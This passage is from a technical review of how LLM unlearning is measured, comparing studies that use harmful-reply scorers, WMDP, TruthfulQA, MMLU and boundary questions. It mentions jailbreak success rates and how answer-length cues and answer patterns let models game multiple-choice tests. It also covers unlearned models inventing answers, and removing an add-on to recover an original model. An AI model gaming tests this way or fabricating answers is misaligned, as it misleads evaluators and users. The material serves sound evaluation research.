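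Three studies show how much the choice of scorer might matter. All three applied LLMU's approach to OPT-2.7B, a small open model, with PKU-SafeRLHF as the forget set. For scoring, Yao and colleagues used a moderation classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, and Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on toxic online comments.

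| Study | Scorer | Harmful replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 52.5% | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 with worked examples | 54% | 3.5% |
| Arora and colleagues | Classifier trained on toxic comments | 41% | 11% |

The "before" column gives the clearer comparison, because the studies used the same model and had not yet applied unlearning. The comment classifier found fewer harmful replies, which is what we would expect if it missed harmful advice in polite language. The studies may also have sampled different questions and generated text differently, so the scorer may not explain the whole gap. The differences after unlearning could also reflect training choices.

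Every classifier makes two kinds of error, and both matter most when harmful replies are rare. If h is the true share of harmful replies, the share that a classifier reports is

reported share = h × detection rate + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate

A classifier that detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag about 6.7% of a model's replies if 2% were truly harmful, and 5% if none were. Such errors are far too small to explain a fall from 54% to 3%, but a difference between 6% and 7% may reflect the classifier's errors more than any difference between the models.

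HarmBench uses its own trained judge model, which agreed with human labels in more than 90% of cases. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but the errors may be concentrated in technical subjects, where the judge has to distinguish real help from text that only sounds plausible.

Perspective API scores also change over time. Google has updated the service without keeping old versions available to researchers, and Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues showed in 2023 that rescoring the same text could change how methods ranked. Lu and colleagues reported using the API from January to May 2022 and warned that it reflects some social biases. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026. Researchers will then be unable to compare new models with the old results, even approximately, unless they switch to a classifier they can store and rerun.

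Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, use Toxic-BERT, a small open classifier, to score continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and replies to PKU-SafeRLHF questions. Using a fixed classifier makes the results repeatable. However, Toxic-BERT is a poor match for many of the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, because a helpful answer about committing fraud need not contain any rude words.

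### What unlearning studies found with these tests

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. They still help in interpreting later papers, which reuse the same forget sets and often the same measures of success.

LLMU's near-zero rate of harmful replies for Llama 2 came from questions the model had been trained to unlearn. Yao and colleagues also tested 200 questions from the same collection that they had left out of training, and the rate of harmful replies on these fell from 51.5% to 3%. They concluded that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour as well as the individual examples.

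The second result shows that the effect spread to new questions, but not that the model lost a concept, because a model that printed blank space after anything resembling a PKU-SafeRLHF question would pass both tests. LLMU's Llama 2 came close to doing that. Most of its output for these questions was a single character repeated, so the researchers considered a fluency score meaningless.

Some of their other observations also suggest caution. In an early trial with plain reversed training on a smaller model, the loss on harmful answers had risen past 60 after about 200 batches, which meant those answers had become extremely improbable by that measure. The model still gave harmful replies, and stopped only after about 1,000 batches. They also found that when the forget and retain sets had different formats, a model could learn to decide what to write from the prompt's format alone, without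 unlearning the subject.

To prevent this, they took their retain set from TruthfulQA, which has the same question-and-answer format. They also used TruthfulQA questions to check whether unlearning had preserved normal answers. A separate model rated Llama 2's answers almost the same before and after unlearning (−3.34 and −3.44). This check was lenient because LLMU trains the model to preserve its behaviour on that kind of question.

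SKU's developers wanted to avoid the nonsense. Their method first trains a copy of the model to be worse, using harmful answers, harmful answers matched to the wrong questions, and a term that pushes its normal answers away from the original's. It then subtracts the change from the original parameters:

unlearned parameters = original parameters − (worse parameters − original parameters)

On Llama 2 7B, SKU lowered the harmful rate from 57% to 3%. LLMU lowered it to 3.5%, but its text had a perplexity above 1,000 on both harmful and normal questions. SKU's perplexity was 27 on harmful questions and 25 on normal ones, where the original model scored 20. Judged by the harmful rate alone, the two methods would have looked equally good. Without the mismatched harmful answers mixed in, SKU's harmful rate was 28.5%.

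The improvement in fluency is convincing, but the experiment can't show whether SKU removed what its developers call "harmful knowledge" or just trained the model to answer differently. They tested only direct requests and left jailbreaks for future work.

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines unlearning when requests to remove material keep arriving. Its system, O3, leaves the original model's parameters frozen and trains a small add-on. A separate detector estimates how closely each prompt resembles the unlearned material, and this estimate determines how strongly O3 applies the add-on.

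A toxicity test of the unlearning method O3 used 200 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, split into three successive unlearning requests. O3's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.057 after the first request and 0.050 after the third. On PKU-SafeRLHF it fell from 0.061 to 0.046, while the two competing methods ended at about 0.071. These results support O3 over the competing methods, but they don't show how much unlearning changed toxicity overall because the paper gives no score for the original Llama 2 model in this test.

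Gao and colleagues separately tested WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, training on 70% of them and holding back 20% for the final test. After two requests, accuracy on the held-back questions was 12.8%, about half the rate expected from random guessing. The model was therefore probably failing to give a valid answer or avoiding the right one, which suggests a change in how it responds more than a very thorough loss of knowledge.

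SafeLLM (2025) tested jailbreaks, which SKU's developers had not done. Its method finds the words that contribute most to a harmful reply, traces them to particular layers and adjusts the parameters there. Li and colleagues trained models on requests from AdvBench and tested them on questions from StrongREJECT and GPTFuzzer, a tool for generating jailbreaks.

SafeLLM, an unlearning method, cut the jailbreak success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 84.1% to 7.9% on the StrongREJECT questions and from 78.3% to 6.7% on the GPTFuzzer questions. These are strong results for a defence that saw none of the jailbreak prompts in training. On StrongREJECT, DPO, a common way of training a model on preferred answers, left the rate at 24.5%. An earlier unlearning method, Safe Unlearning, reached 6.9% on the same model and questions, so the results don't establish that SafeLLM is the best unlearning method.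 The study also reports only success rates, not how useful the answers were, which StrongREJECT was designed to grade.

One check by SafeLLM's developers suggests that unlearning made a narrower change than the irreversible forgetting they describe. After unlearning, they asked the model harmless questions related to the harmful ones, and it correctly explained what computer viruses do and how a muscle relaxant used in surgery works. They reasonably present this as evidence that useful knowledge survived, but it also means the model kept facts that the harmful answers had relied on.

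The method of Anjarlekar and Pombra, called GRIN, looks for parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. It gives each parameter the score

|forget gradient| ÷ (|retain gradient| + ε)

where a gradient measures how much a small change to the parameter would affect the loss, and ε is a small number that prevents division by nearly zero. GRIN adds random noise to the highest-scoring parameters and then trains only those with an existing unlearning method.

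The GRIN experiments measured toxic behaviour with Toxic-BERT scores and cybersecurity knowledge with accuracy on WMDP. On Zephyr-7B, GRIN lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 45% to 26%, which is consistent with guessing, while general knowledge on MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.7%. Using separate tests is better than treating a toxicity score as a measure of knowledge. But the toxicity and cybersecurity experiments also used separate forget sets, so we can't tell from them whether making a model less toxic changes its knowledge of computer attacks.

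In 2026, Pan and Wang used WMDP to measure refusal, so a WMDP score can reflect either a model's knowledge or its willingness to answer, depending on the paper.

### Do the scores say anything about knowledge?

LLMU's performance on WMDP is the best evidence that a model's responses can get much worse while it keeps most of its knowledge. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B scored 59.5% in biology, losing only 11% or 15% of its margin above chance, depending on which version of the benchmark supplies the starting score. Yet its score on MT-Bench, which uses a judge model to rate conversation from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

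So the model had become useless in conversation but could still pick the right answer about hazardous biology far more often than chance. The WMDP paper does not report how often this model gave harmful replies. A model with that conversation score seems unlikely to have given much practical help with a harmful request, so it would probably have scored as very safe on PKU-SafeRLHF or StrongREJECT.

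Damage that ruins a model's written replies can leave its ability to answer WMDP questions intact. To write a useful reply, the model has to choose hundreds of tokens in a sensible order, and one kind of damage can ruin them all, whereas a WMDP question only requires it to rank the correct letter above three others.

One could object that the WMDP researchers tested LLMU on a task it wasn't designed for. Yao and colleagues wanted to stop harmful answers, and said that nonsense was an acceptable result when developers had only examples of bad behaviour to train on. The poor WMDP result therefore doesn't prove that LLMU failed at its own task, but it does show why success at that task can't replace a knowledge test. A cleaner experiment would run both WMDP and a harmful-request benchmark on one model before and after unlearning PKU-SafeRLHF.

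A model may also comply with a dangerous request without knowing enough to answer it correctly. For example, a model that knows almost no virology may write a fluent but wrong answer. A test of willingness should count that answer against the model because it complied, but the resulting score would greatly overstate the model's knowledge.

A harmful-request benchmark can still provide evidence of knowledge when the model gives a detailed answer and an expert confirms that it is correct. The model must have had the knowledge, unless the prompt supplied it. A refusal or a blank reply is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it could have many other causes. For WMDP, by contrast, Li, Pan and colleagues trust a low score more than a high one.

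Toxicity scores, whether high or low, provide almost no evidence about whether a model has hazardous knowledge. This would be true even with a perfectly accurate classifier, because RealToxicityPrompts contains no questions about hazardous subjects.

These tests are still important. For someone who reaches a model only through a company's website, a model that reliably refuses may be as unhelpful as one that doesn't know the answer. Yao and colleagues also argue that a user who gets one harmful answer among hundreds of good ones may immediately lose confidence in the product. Developers also have good reason to reduce insults and discrimination, whatever the effect on dangerous knowledge.

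This defence is strongest when the developer controls access and the test includes serious attempts to bypass refusals. The HarmBench results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show why both conditions matter, since the model complied with few direct requests but with most under the strongest attack. SafeLLM's tests included jailbreaks, which makes them more informative on this point than SKU's.

The defence is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. O3, for example, adds a component to a model whose original parameters never change. Its toxicity scores apply to the complete system, but a user with a copy could remove the component and recover the original model.

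## What do TruthfulQA and general-knowledge tests add?

Besides a WMDP score, most unlearning papers test whether the model kept its other abilities, with MMLU or MT-Bench, and some test whether it still answers truthfully, often with TruthfulQA. These additional tests help show what else unlearning damaged, although the usual averages miss much of that damage. They can't show that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

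### How TruthfulQA works

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and target common misconceptions, such as the false belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis.

TruthfulQA's writers drafted questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on GPT-3, and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more of the same kind without trying them on the model first. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at reproducing common falsehoods.

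In the free-answer version, the model writes a short reply, and a judge decides whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. Lin and her co-authors used human judges and also trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so newer studies use other judges, and their scores aren't strictly comparable with the originals.

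There are also two multiple-choice versions, which use the probability that the model gives to each listed answer. MC1 has one true answer per question, and the model is correct if it gives that answer the highest probability. MC2 can have several true answers:

MC2 score = total probability of the true answers ÷ total probability of all the listed answers

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 to a question's two true answers, and 0.04 and 0.02 to its two false ones. The MC2 score for that question is (0.03 + 0.01) ÷ 0.10, or 0.4.

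TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions were easy to game. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree scored 79.6% on MC1 by using patterns in the answers, without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false one, and recommended it over MC1 and MC2. They added that most models score similarly on the old and new versions, so the flaw matters most when training could have taught a model the patterns.

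Some of the answer labels are also open to dispute. Outsiders who checked a sample for the original team disagreed with a few per cent of the reference answers. With 817 questions, the standard error is up to 1.7 percentage points, so a change of a point or two after unlearning means little.

### Three uses of TruthfulQA in unlearning

Researchers often use TruthfulQA as the retain set, as in LLMU, and Arora and colleagues followed that setup. Used this way, it is training data, and its score does not measure whether unlearning worked.

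TruthfulQA also serves as a test of retained ability. Llama 2's answers received nearly identical ratings before and after LLMU, but those ratings measured general quality, not agreement with TruthfulQA's labels. Yao and colleagues also measured how similar the answers were to the original model's, with higher scores meaning more similar. Two sets of answers from the original model scored −0.42 against each other, while answers after LLMU scored −1.32 against the original's. LLMU therefore changed the answers a good deal, even though it barely changed their quality rating.

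Arora and colleagues used a similar measure. They report that unlearning increased the similarity to the original model, but their figures show a decrease, from −0.66 to −0.94 for OPT-1.3B and from −0.91 to −1.01 for OPT-2.7B.

RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people, uses TruthfulQA more directly. It reports MC1 accuracy before and after unlearning to check whether the model has become less truthful, which is reasonable within the limits of MC1.

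Finally, the goal of unlearning may be to make a model state fewer falsehoods, in which case TruthfulQA measures success directly. Xinshuo Hu and colleagues (2023), for example, trained a small add-on to give untruthful answers, separated out the general skills it had also learned, and subtracted the rest from the model.

Yao and colleagues had the same aim in one experiment but used TruthfulQA differently. Their forget set came from HaluEval, a collection of questions paired with invented false answers, and TruthfulQA again represented normal behaviour. They call its questions "benignly straightforward", an odd description of a test designed to draw out wrong answers. They also say the model could distinguish the two collections and respond to each accordingly. If so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid a style of question, which is a much weaker result than learning to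 avoid falsehoods.

### Why truthfulness can't stand in for lost knowledge

TruthfulQA does not test knowledge of weapons or how to attack computers, so a model could answer all 817 questions truthfully and still have expert-level knowledge of virology. A model that replied "I have no comment" every time would also get a perfect truthfulness score on the free-answer version, regardless of what dangerous knowledge it retained.

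We also can't learn anything about the forget set from a change in the score. If unlearning lowers the score, the method may have damaged the model's general knowledge or made it more likely to repeat misconceptions. If unlearning raises it, the model may just have become more cautious.

A truthfulness test with questions about the removed subject could be useful, because a model that has lost some knowledge can output "I don't know", gibberish, or an invented answer. WMDP's letter-based scoring cannot distinguish these responses.

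### Does an unlearned model admit that it doesn't know?

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine unlearning methods, mostly on Zephyr-7B. Under the paper's definition, an honest unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on everything it was meant to retain. When asked about the forgotten subject, it says it doesn't know, and it gives the same answer if asked again. Inventing a replacement for the lost fact counts as dishonest, so a model that calls Harry Potter an actor would fail.

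The study uses the word "lie" loosely. Lying means saying something you believe to be false, and the study doesn't test what the model believes. It measures whether the model invents answers and whether it gives inconsistent ones.

One example shows why this matters to ordinary users. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the model unlearned with RMU made up a description of the drug, while the one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. The tokens are useless, but they are less harmful than a false description that a user might believe.

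The main measure is the rejection rate, which is the share of forget-set questions that the model declines to answer or says it can't answer. Gu and colleagues used about 1,200 questions based on WMDP's biology test, without the answer options. Whenever the model declined, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. This gives a second figure:

rejection rate after two rounds = rejection rate × share of refusals that survive the follow-up

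The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. BLUR is a variant of RMU, "IDK" means extra training on replies such as "I don't know", and ReVa is the study's own method.

| Model | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then IDK | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

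RMU removed most of the model's ability to pick the right answers but did not make its replies any more likely to express ignorance. Gu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary replies when checked against a judge model. The refusal rates for RMU and the original model are both below 2.3%, so neither is clearly different from zero.

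ReVa replaces RMU's random target with the model's average activations on 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons one particular man has. The RMU step still has to come first. Without it, the model declined only 2.4% of questions and its WMDP biology score stayed at 64.7%.

Training on "I don't know" replies without any other unlearning also left the knowledge in place. In a second model, it raised the rejection rate from 5.9% to 15.0%, while the WMDP biology score barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model had learned to decline some questions it could still answer. A high rejection rate therefore suggests successful unlearning only when the knowledge score is also low.

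ReVa's improvement is only partial. In a longer test with five rounds of questions, the model declined 64.0% of questions in the first round but 25.5% in the fifth. The two-round test may also overstate some models' consistency. In its follow-up, the model had to answer yes or no to whether it was sure that it didn't know, and "yes" counted as consistent, so a model that tends to agree with any question would score well.

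Results differed on multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the WMDP questions, and models trained with some methods based on reversed training picked it very often. The researchers then replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. The second model, when trained with NPO, picked "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the weather sentence 71.1% of the time, so it was choosing the last position regardless of the text. When the researchers shuffled the options, Zephyr-7B trained with NPO picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

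ReVa did poorly here too. After RMU and ReVa, Zephyr-7B declined to answer about six in ten open questions but chose "I don't know" for fewer than one in ten multiple-choice questions. If the model could consistently identify the knowledge it had lost, the two rates should be closer. It more likely learned a way of replying to open questions.

Students and doctors are better off with a model that admits ignorance, because they might believe an invented answer. It is less clear that admitting ignorance helps prevent misuse, since a confident wrong answer could also waste an attacker's time. But developers can't count on invented answers being wrong, and most people who ask about biology are not attackers. Honesty is therefore worth measuring for legitimate users, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of forgetting.

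### How MMLU and MT-Bench measure what was kept

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has about 14,000 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Researchers usually score it the same way as WMDP. Its breadth makes it good at detecting general damage, because a method that harms the whole model will lower scores in most subjects and therefore the average.

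MT-Bench, the conversation test from Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. Li and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate the replies from 1 to 10.

The two tests can give sharply conflicting results. The table shows the WMDP paper's results for two other methods, SCRUB and SSD, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers.

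| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 |

SCRUB lowered the model's MMLU score much less than SSD did, but the SCRUB model could barely hold a conversation. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' NPO model scored 43.7% on MMLU, well above chance, but followed none of the instructions in a separate test. It also answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model. Three other badly damaged models also got exactly 53, so even those correct answers may be an artifact of how the test was scored.

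A paper that reports only MMLU scores can therefore miss that the model no longer works as an assistant. Adding MT-Bench mostly fixes this, but neither test is good at detecting damage confined to a narrow subject.

### How an average hides local damage

MMLU's overall score usually weights each subject by its number of questions:

change in overall score = sum over subjects of (subject's share of questions × change in subject's score)

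The two MMLU subjects closest to what WMDP tests are virology, with 166 of the 14,042 test questions (1.2%), and computer security, with 100 (0.7%). Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is about chance, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Together, these two drops account for less than half a point of the fall in the overall score, which went from 58.1% to 57.1%. Even if accuracy on both subjects had dropped to chance, the two drops together would have lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

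MT-Bench has the same weakness. If one of its 80 questions was about virology and the model's rating on it fell from 8 to 1, the model's average rating would fall by less than 0.1.

The damage was local and didn't extend to all of biology or computing. In the earlier version of the paper, which used the method CUT, Zephyr-7B's college biology score hardly changed, going from 65.3% to 64.6%. The larger Yi-34B's score dropped more, from 88.2% to 81.9%, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, and present this as a problem for future methods.

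They saw the same thing with harmless subjects. When they used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, the score on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. The score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. The overall MMLU score fell by 4.1 points, mostly from the intended loss, since professional law alone makes up more than a tenth of the test.

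Reporting scores for the nearest subjects separately helps, but MMLU's virology questions are unreliable. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand and found errors in 57% of those on virology, including wrong answer labels and unclear questions. These errors may explain why GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on virology in the WMDP paper, compared with 93.9% on college biology. A fall from 52.4% to chance is still a real loss, but smaller changes are hard to interpret.

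### Boundary questions

Boundary questions are harmless expert-level questions on subjects closely related to the one removed. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026) wrote a set of them for WMDP++, an extension of WMDP that also includes recovery tests.

The language model GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 categories for biology and 25 for cybersecurity. It then wrote four harmless questions for each category, making 100 per field. It was told to match the technical depth and style of WMDP while keeping to safe topics. In biology, these included how molecules work, how organisms evolved and the principles of diagnosis.

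After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.7% to 57.6%, and its score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. But its score on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%. Anyone who saw only the MMLU results would have concluded that RMU had almost no side effects.

Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models, and in biology MMLU fell by more than five points in every case except RMU on Zephyr-7B. These results lend less support to their broader conclusion that MMLU appears largely stable while nearby knowledge collapses. With most of the other nine combinations, the drop in MMLU would have been some warning, though it would have understated the damage to nearby subjects.

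The boundary scores are more informative when compared with the WMDP scores. The table gives the biology results for Zephyr-7B. The last two columns show how much of its margin above chance the model lost on each set of questions. The OrthoGrad method adjusts each forgetting step so that it conflicts less with the retain set.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | Boundary biology | WMDP margin lost | Boundary margin lost |
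|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7% | 65.9% | 98% | – | – |
| RMU | 57.6% | 31.7% | 47% | 84% | 70% |
| ELM | 52.8% | 26.6% | 28% | 96% | 96% |
| NPO | 42.3% | 25.3% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| SimNPO | 47.4% | 45.6% | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| OrthoGrad | 52.7% | 30.7% | 36% | 86% | 85% |

The last two columns are close for every method except RMU, where the gap is still modest. SimNPO has the best boundary score, but it removed only half of the WMDP margin. The cybersecurity results for Zephyr-7B look similar, with RMU losing 68% of the WMDP margin and 70% of the boundary margin. The two losses differ more on Llama-3-8B, where OrthoGrad lost 86% of the cybersecurity margin on WMDP but only 56% on the boundary questions.

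These figures suggest that the methods hardly distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones on the same topics. This is a serious problem for developers who want to remove only hazardous knowledge, because researchers and defenders are the people most likely to ask the harmless questions.

Some loss on the boundary questions may be unavoidable with any unlearning method. The questions come from the same categories as WMDP and imitate its style, and WMDP itself contains only publishable knowledge, so the two sets are very similar. Diamant and colleagues treat any large fall on the boundary questions as undesirable. A fairer standard would be the score of a model that had never read the hazardous texts. That score might also be below 98%, but they did not test such a model.

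### How good is the boundary set?

With only 100 questions per field, the boundary scores are imprecise. For RMU's 47%, the standard error is

√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 100)

or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 37% to 57%. A fall from 98% is far too large to be chance. Comparisons between methods are less secure. RMU's lead of 11 points over OrthoGrad is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, if we treat the two scores as independent, and the gap between ELM and NPO means nothing. With four questions per category, the set also can't show which topics suffered most.

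A human expert reviewed the cybersecurity questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. For biology, Diamant and colleagues relied on three language models, including GPT-5.2, which had written the questions. They argue that the cybersecurity review shows that the process works, but it may still fail in biology, and the models may all miss the same errors. The two unmodified models' answers matched the answer key on 98% and 100% of the biology questions, which would be unlikely if many of the labels were wrong. This agreement is not evidence that the questions are safe.

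The boundary questions may be much easier than intended, perhaps because the wrong options are implausible or the wording gives the answer away. The instructions asked for PhD-level questions, yet small models from 2023 and 2024 got 96% to 100% of them right. The same models scored only 72% to 75% on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and about 56% on the comparable computing questions. A fall in the score would still show that the model can no longer handle easy, harmless questions about the subject, but it would be weaker evidence that the model has lost expert knowledge.

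A model with a low boundary score may still have the harmless knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 28% on biology questions after unlearning with ELM, but 93% when Diamant and colleagues presented the same questions in a different way, so it still had most of what it needed to answer them.

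## How much of a WMDP score is knowledge of the subject?

O'Brien and colleagues audited all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions and found that language models can get about half of them right from the answer options alone. A model that has lost its hazardous knowledge could therefore still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Guessing from the options alone

The simplest rule tested, always choosing the longest answer, scores 46%. It may work because question writers add detail to make the right answer precise and take less care over the wrong ones.

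O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the four options without the question. All three picked the right answer to the same 405 questions. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the other 868.

| Shown only the options | All 1,273 questions | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | 26.8% |

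Three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20 questions (1,273 ÷ 64). Three models with the accuracies in the table would all be right on about 179 if their correct answers were unrelated. All three were actually right on 405, which suggests that they were using the same cues.

The 868 remaining questions form a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust. Its answers are harder to guess, but Llama 3.3 still got 291 right without seeing the questions, compared with 217 expected by chance. The rule removes a question only if all three models guessed it right, so it removes only the most obvious cases.

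### Splitting the score

The full score is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

full score = (405 × score on guessable questions + 868 × score on robust questions) ÷ 1,273

The table applies this to two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. The "weakly filtered" model's main training phase used the filter described earlier. Its shorter final phase used a lighter filter that removed 4.96% of documents.

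| Model | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions | All 1,273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 297 right (73.33%) | 375 right (43.20%) | 672 right (52.79%) |
| Weakly filtered | 230 right (56.79%) | 294 right (33.87%) | 524 right (41.16%) |

The filtered model's score on the full test probably overstates how much hazardous biology it kept. It got 206 more correct answers than the roughly 318 expected from random guessing, but 129 of those 206 came from the guessable questions, which make up less than a third of the test. On the robust questions it got only 77 more than chance, about the same as Llama 3.3 got without reading the questions. Llama 3.3 is ten times larger and probably a better guesser, so some of the 77 may still reflect knowledge.

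The score on the full test also understates the effect of filtering. The filtered model's margin above chance is 42% smaller than the unfiltered model's on the full test and 51% smaller on the robust questions.

A filtered model could also do badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave both models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that their biology filter flagged. Both robust scores rose by about two points and the gap between the models stayed at roughly ten, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap.

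### When guessing takes knowledge

A model that answers correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question, may still be using knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the missing question is about recycling and answer that. *BenchMarker* treats an item as flawed only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question is wrong. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy from the options alone can't establish that a test is flawed.

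The WMDP audit recorded only whether the three models were right, so the 405 guessable questions probably include some they answered from knowledge as well as some they guessed from surface cues. The filtered model's results support this. It scored 16.5 points below the unfiltered model on the guessable questions and 9.3 points below it on the robust ones. If surface cues alone decided the guessable questions, removing biology papers from the training data should have made little difference to them. The robust score is therefore a useful second figure, but it does not exclude all guessing, and dropping the 405 questions discards some evidence about knowledge.

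### What an ignorant model should score

The audit suggests that even after successful unlearning, a model might score 40% or more on the full test. It would have lost its knowledge of hazardous biology, but with its other abilities intact, it could still pick an answer because it was longer or more specific than the rest.

RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31.2% on the same 1,273 questions, well below the 46% from always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology. RMU probably disrupted the model's ability to use such cues as well as its access to the facts, at least in text about this subject. A score of 25% on the full test can therefore indicate damage, and developers shouldn't treat it as ideal. The "margin lost" figures given earlier for WMDP also include some points that never reflected knowledge of the subject.

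Better questions would help, but trying to keep the correct answer from being the longest can introduce a new cue. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write another 1,000 biology questions, they asked for answers of similar length and told it to try not to make the correct one the longest. If Claude always followed the second instruction, a guesser could rule out the longest answer and get 33%. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reviews another proposal, which is to deduct marks for wrong answers and let the model abstain. This discourages blind guessing, but a model would still score higher by using a good cue.

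### Hiding the options

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. They present the question with one candidate answer at a time and calculate how probable the model finds that answer. After doing this for all four, they count the model as correct if the right answer has the highest score:

score of an answer = log(probability of the answer, given the question) ÷ length of the answer

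The division is necessary because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to have low probabilities. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a four-token answer has 0.6 for every token. The short answer has the higher product (0.20 against 0.13), but the long answer has the higher geometric mean per token (0.60 against 0.45).

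This version is harder to answer without knowledge of the subject because the model is given one answer at a time and can't compare answers to pick the longest or the odd one out. Some bias may remain, since an answer in fluent, typical scientific prose can get a high score whether or not it is true.

Scores are much lower in this format. The table shows five of the seven models in the comparison.

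| Model | All questions | Robust | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Across all seven, the robust score was 8 to 10 points below the full score, and the score with hidden options was 16 to 26 points below it. The larger drop comes only partly from less guessing, because hiding the options also prevents models from comparing them, which is a legitimate way to use partial knowledge.

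The format doesn't work for questions that require comparing the options, such as those that ask which is best or include "all of the above." O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find these questions and removed 197, leaving 1,076. The test may also miss knowledge that a model would phrase differently, because it scores only the exact wording of the listed answer. The model still only has to rank four given answers.

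The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden, so filtering did not have to remove much measurable knowledge to bring the filtered models down to chance. The same result would be more impressive if the unfiltered model had scored 50%.

An unlearning method can also do well in one format and badly in the other. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a training objective that directly lowered the probability of the words in a hazardous answer. The model became much less able to recall the answer, but it could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question. Testing only with the options hidden would have missed this. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested the removal of capabilities with multiple-choice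 questions, so the version with hidden options is the one more often left out.

### Cybersecurity and chemistry

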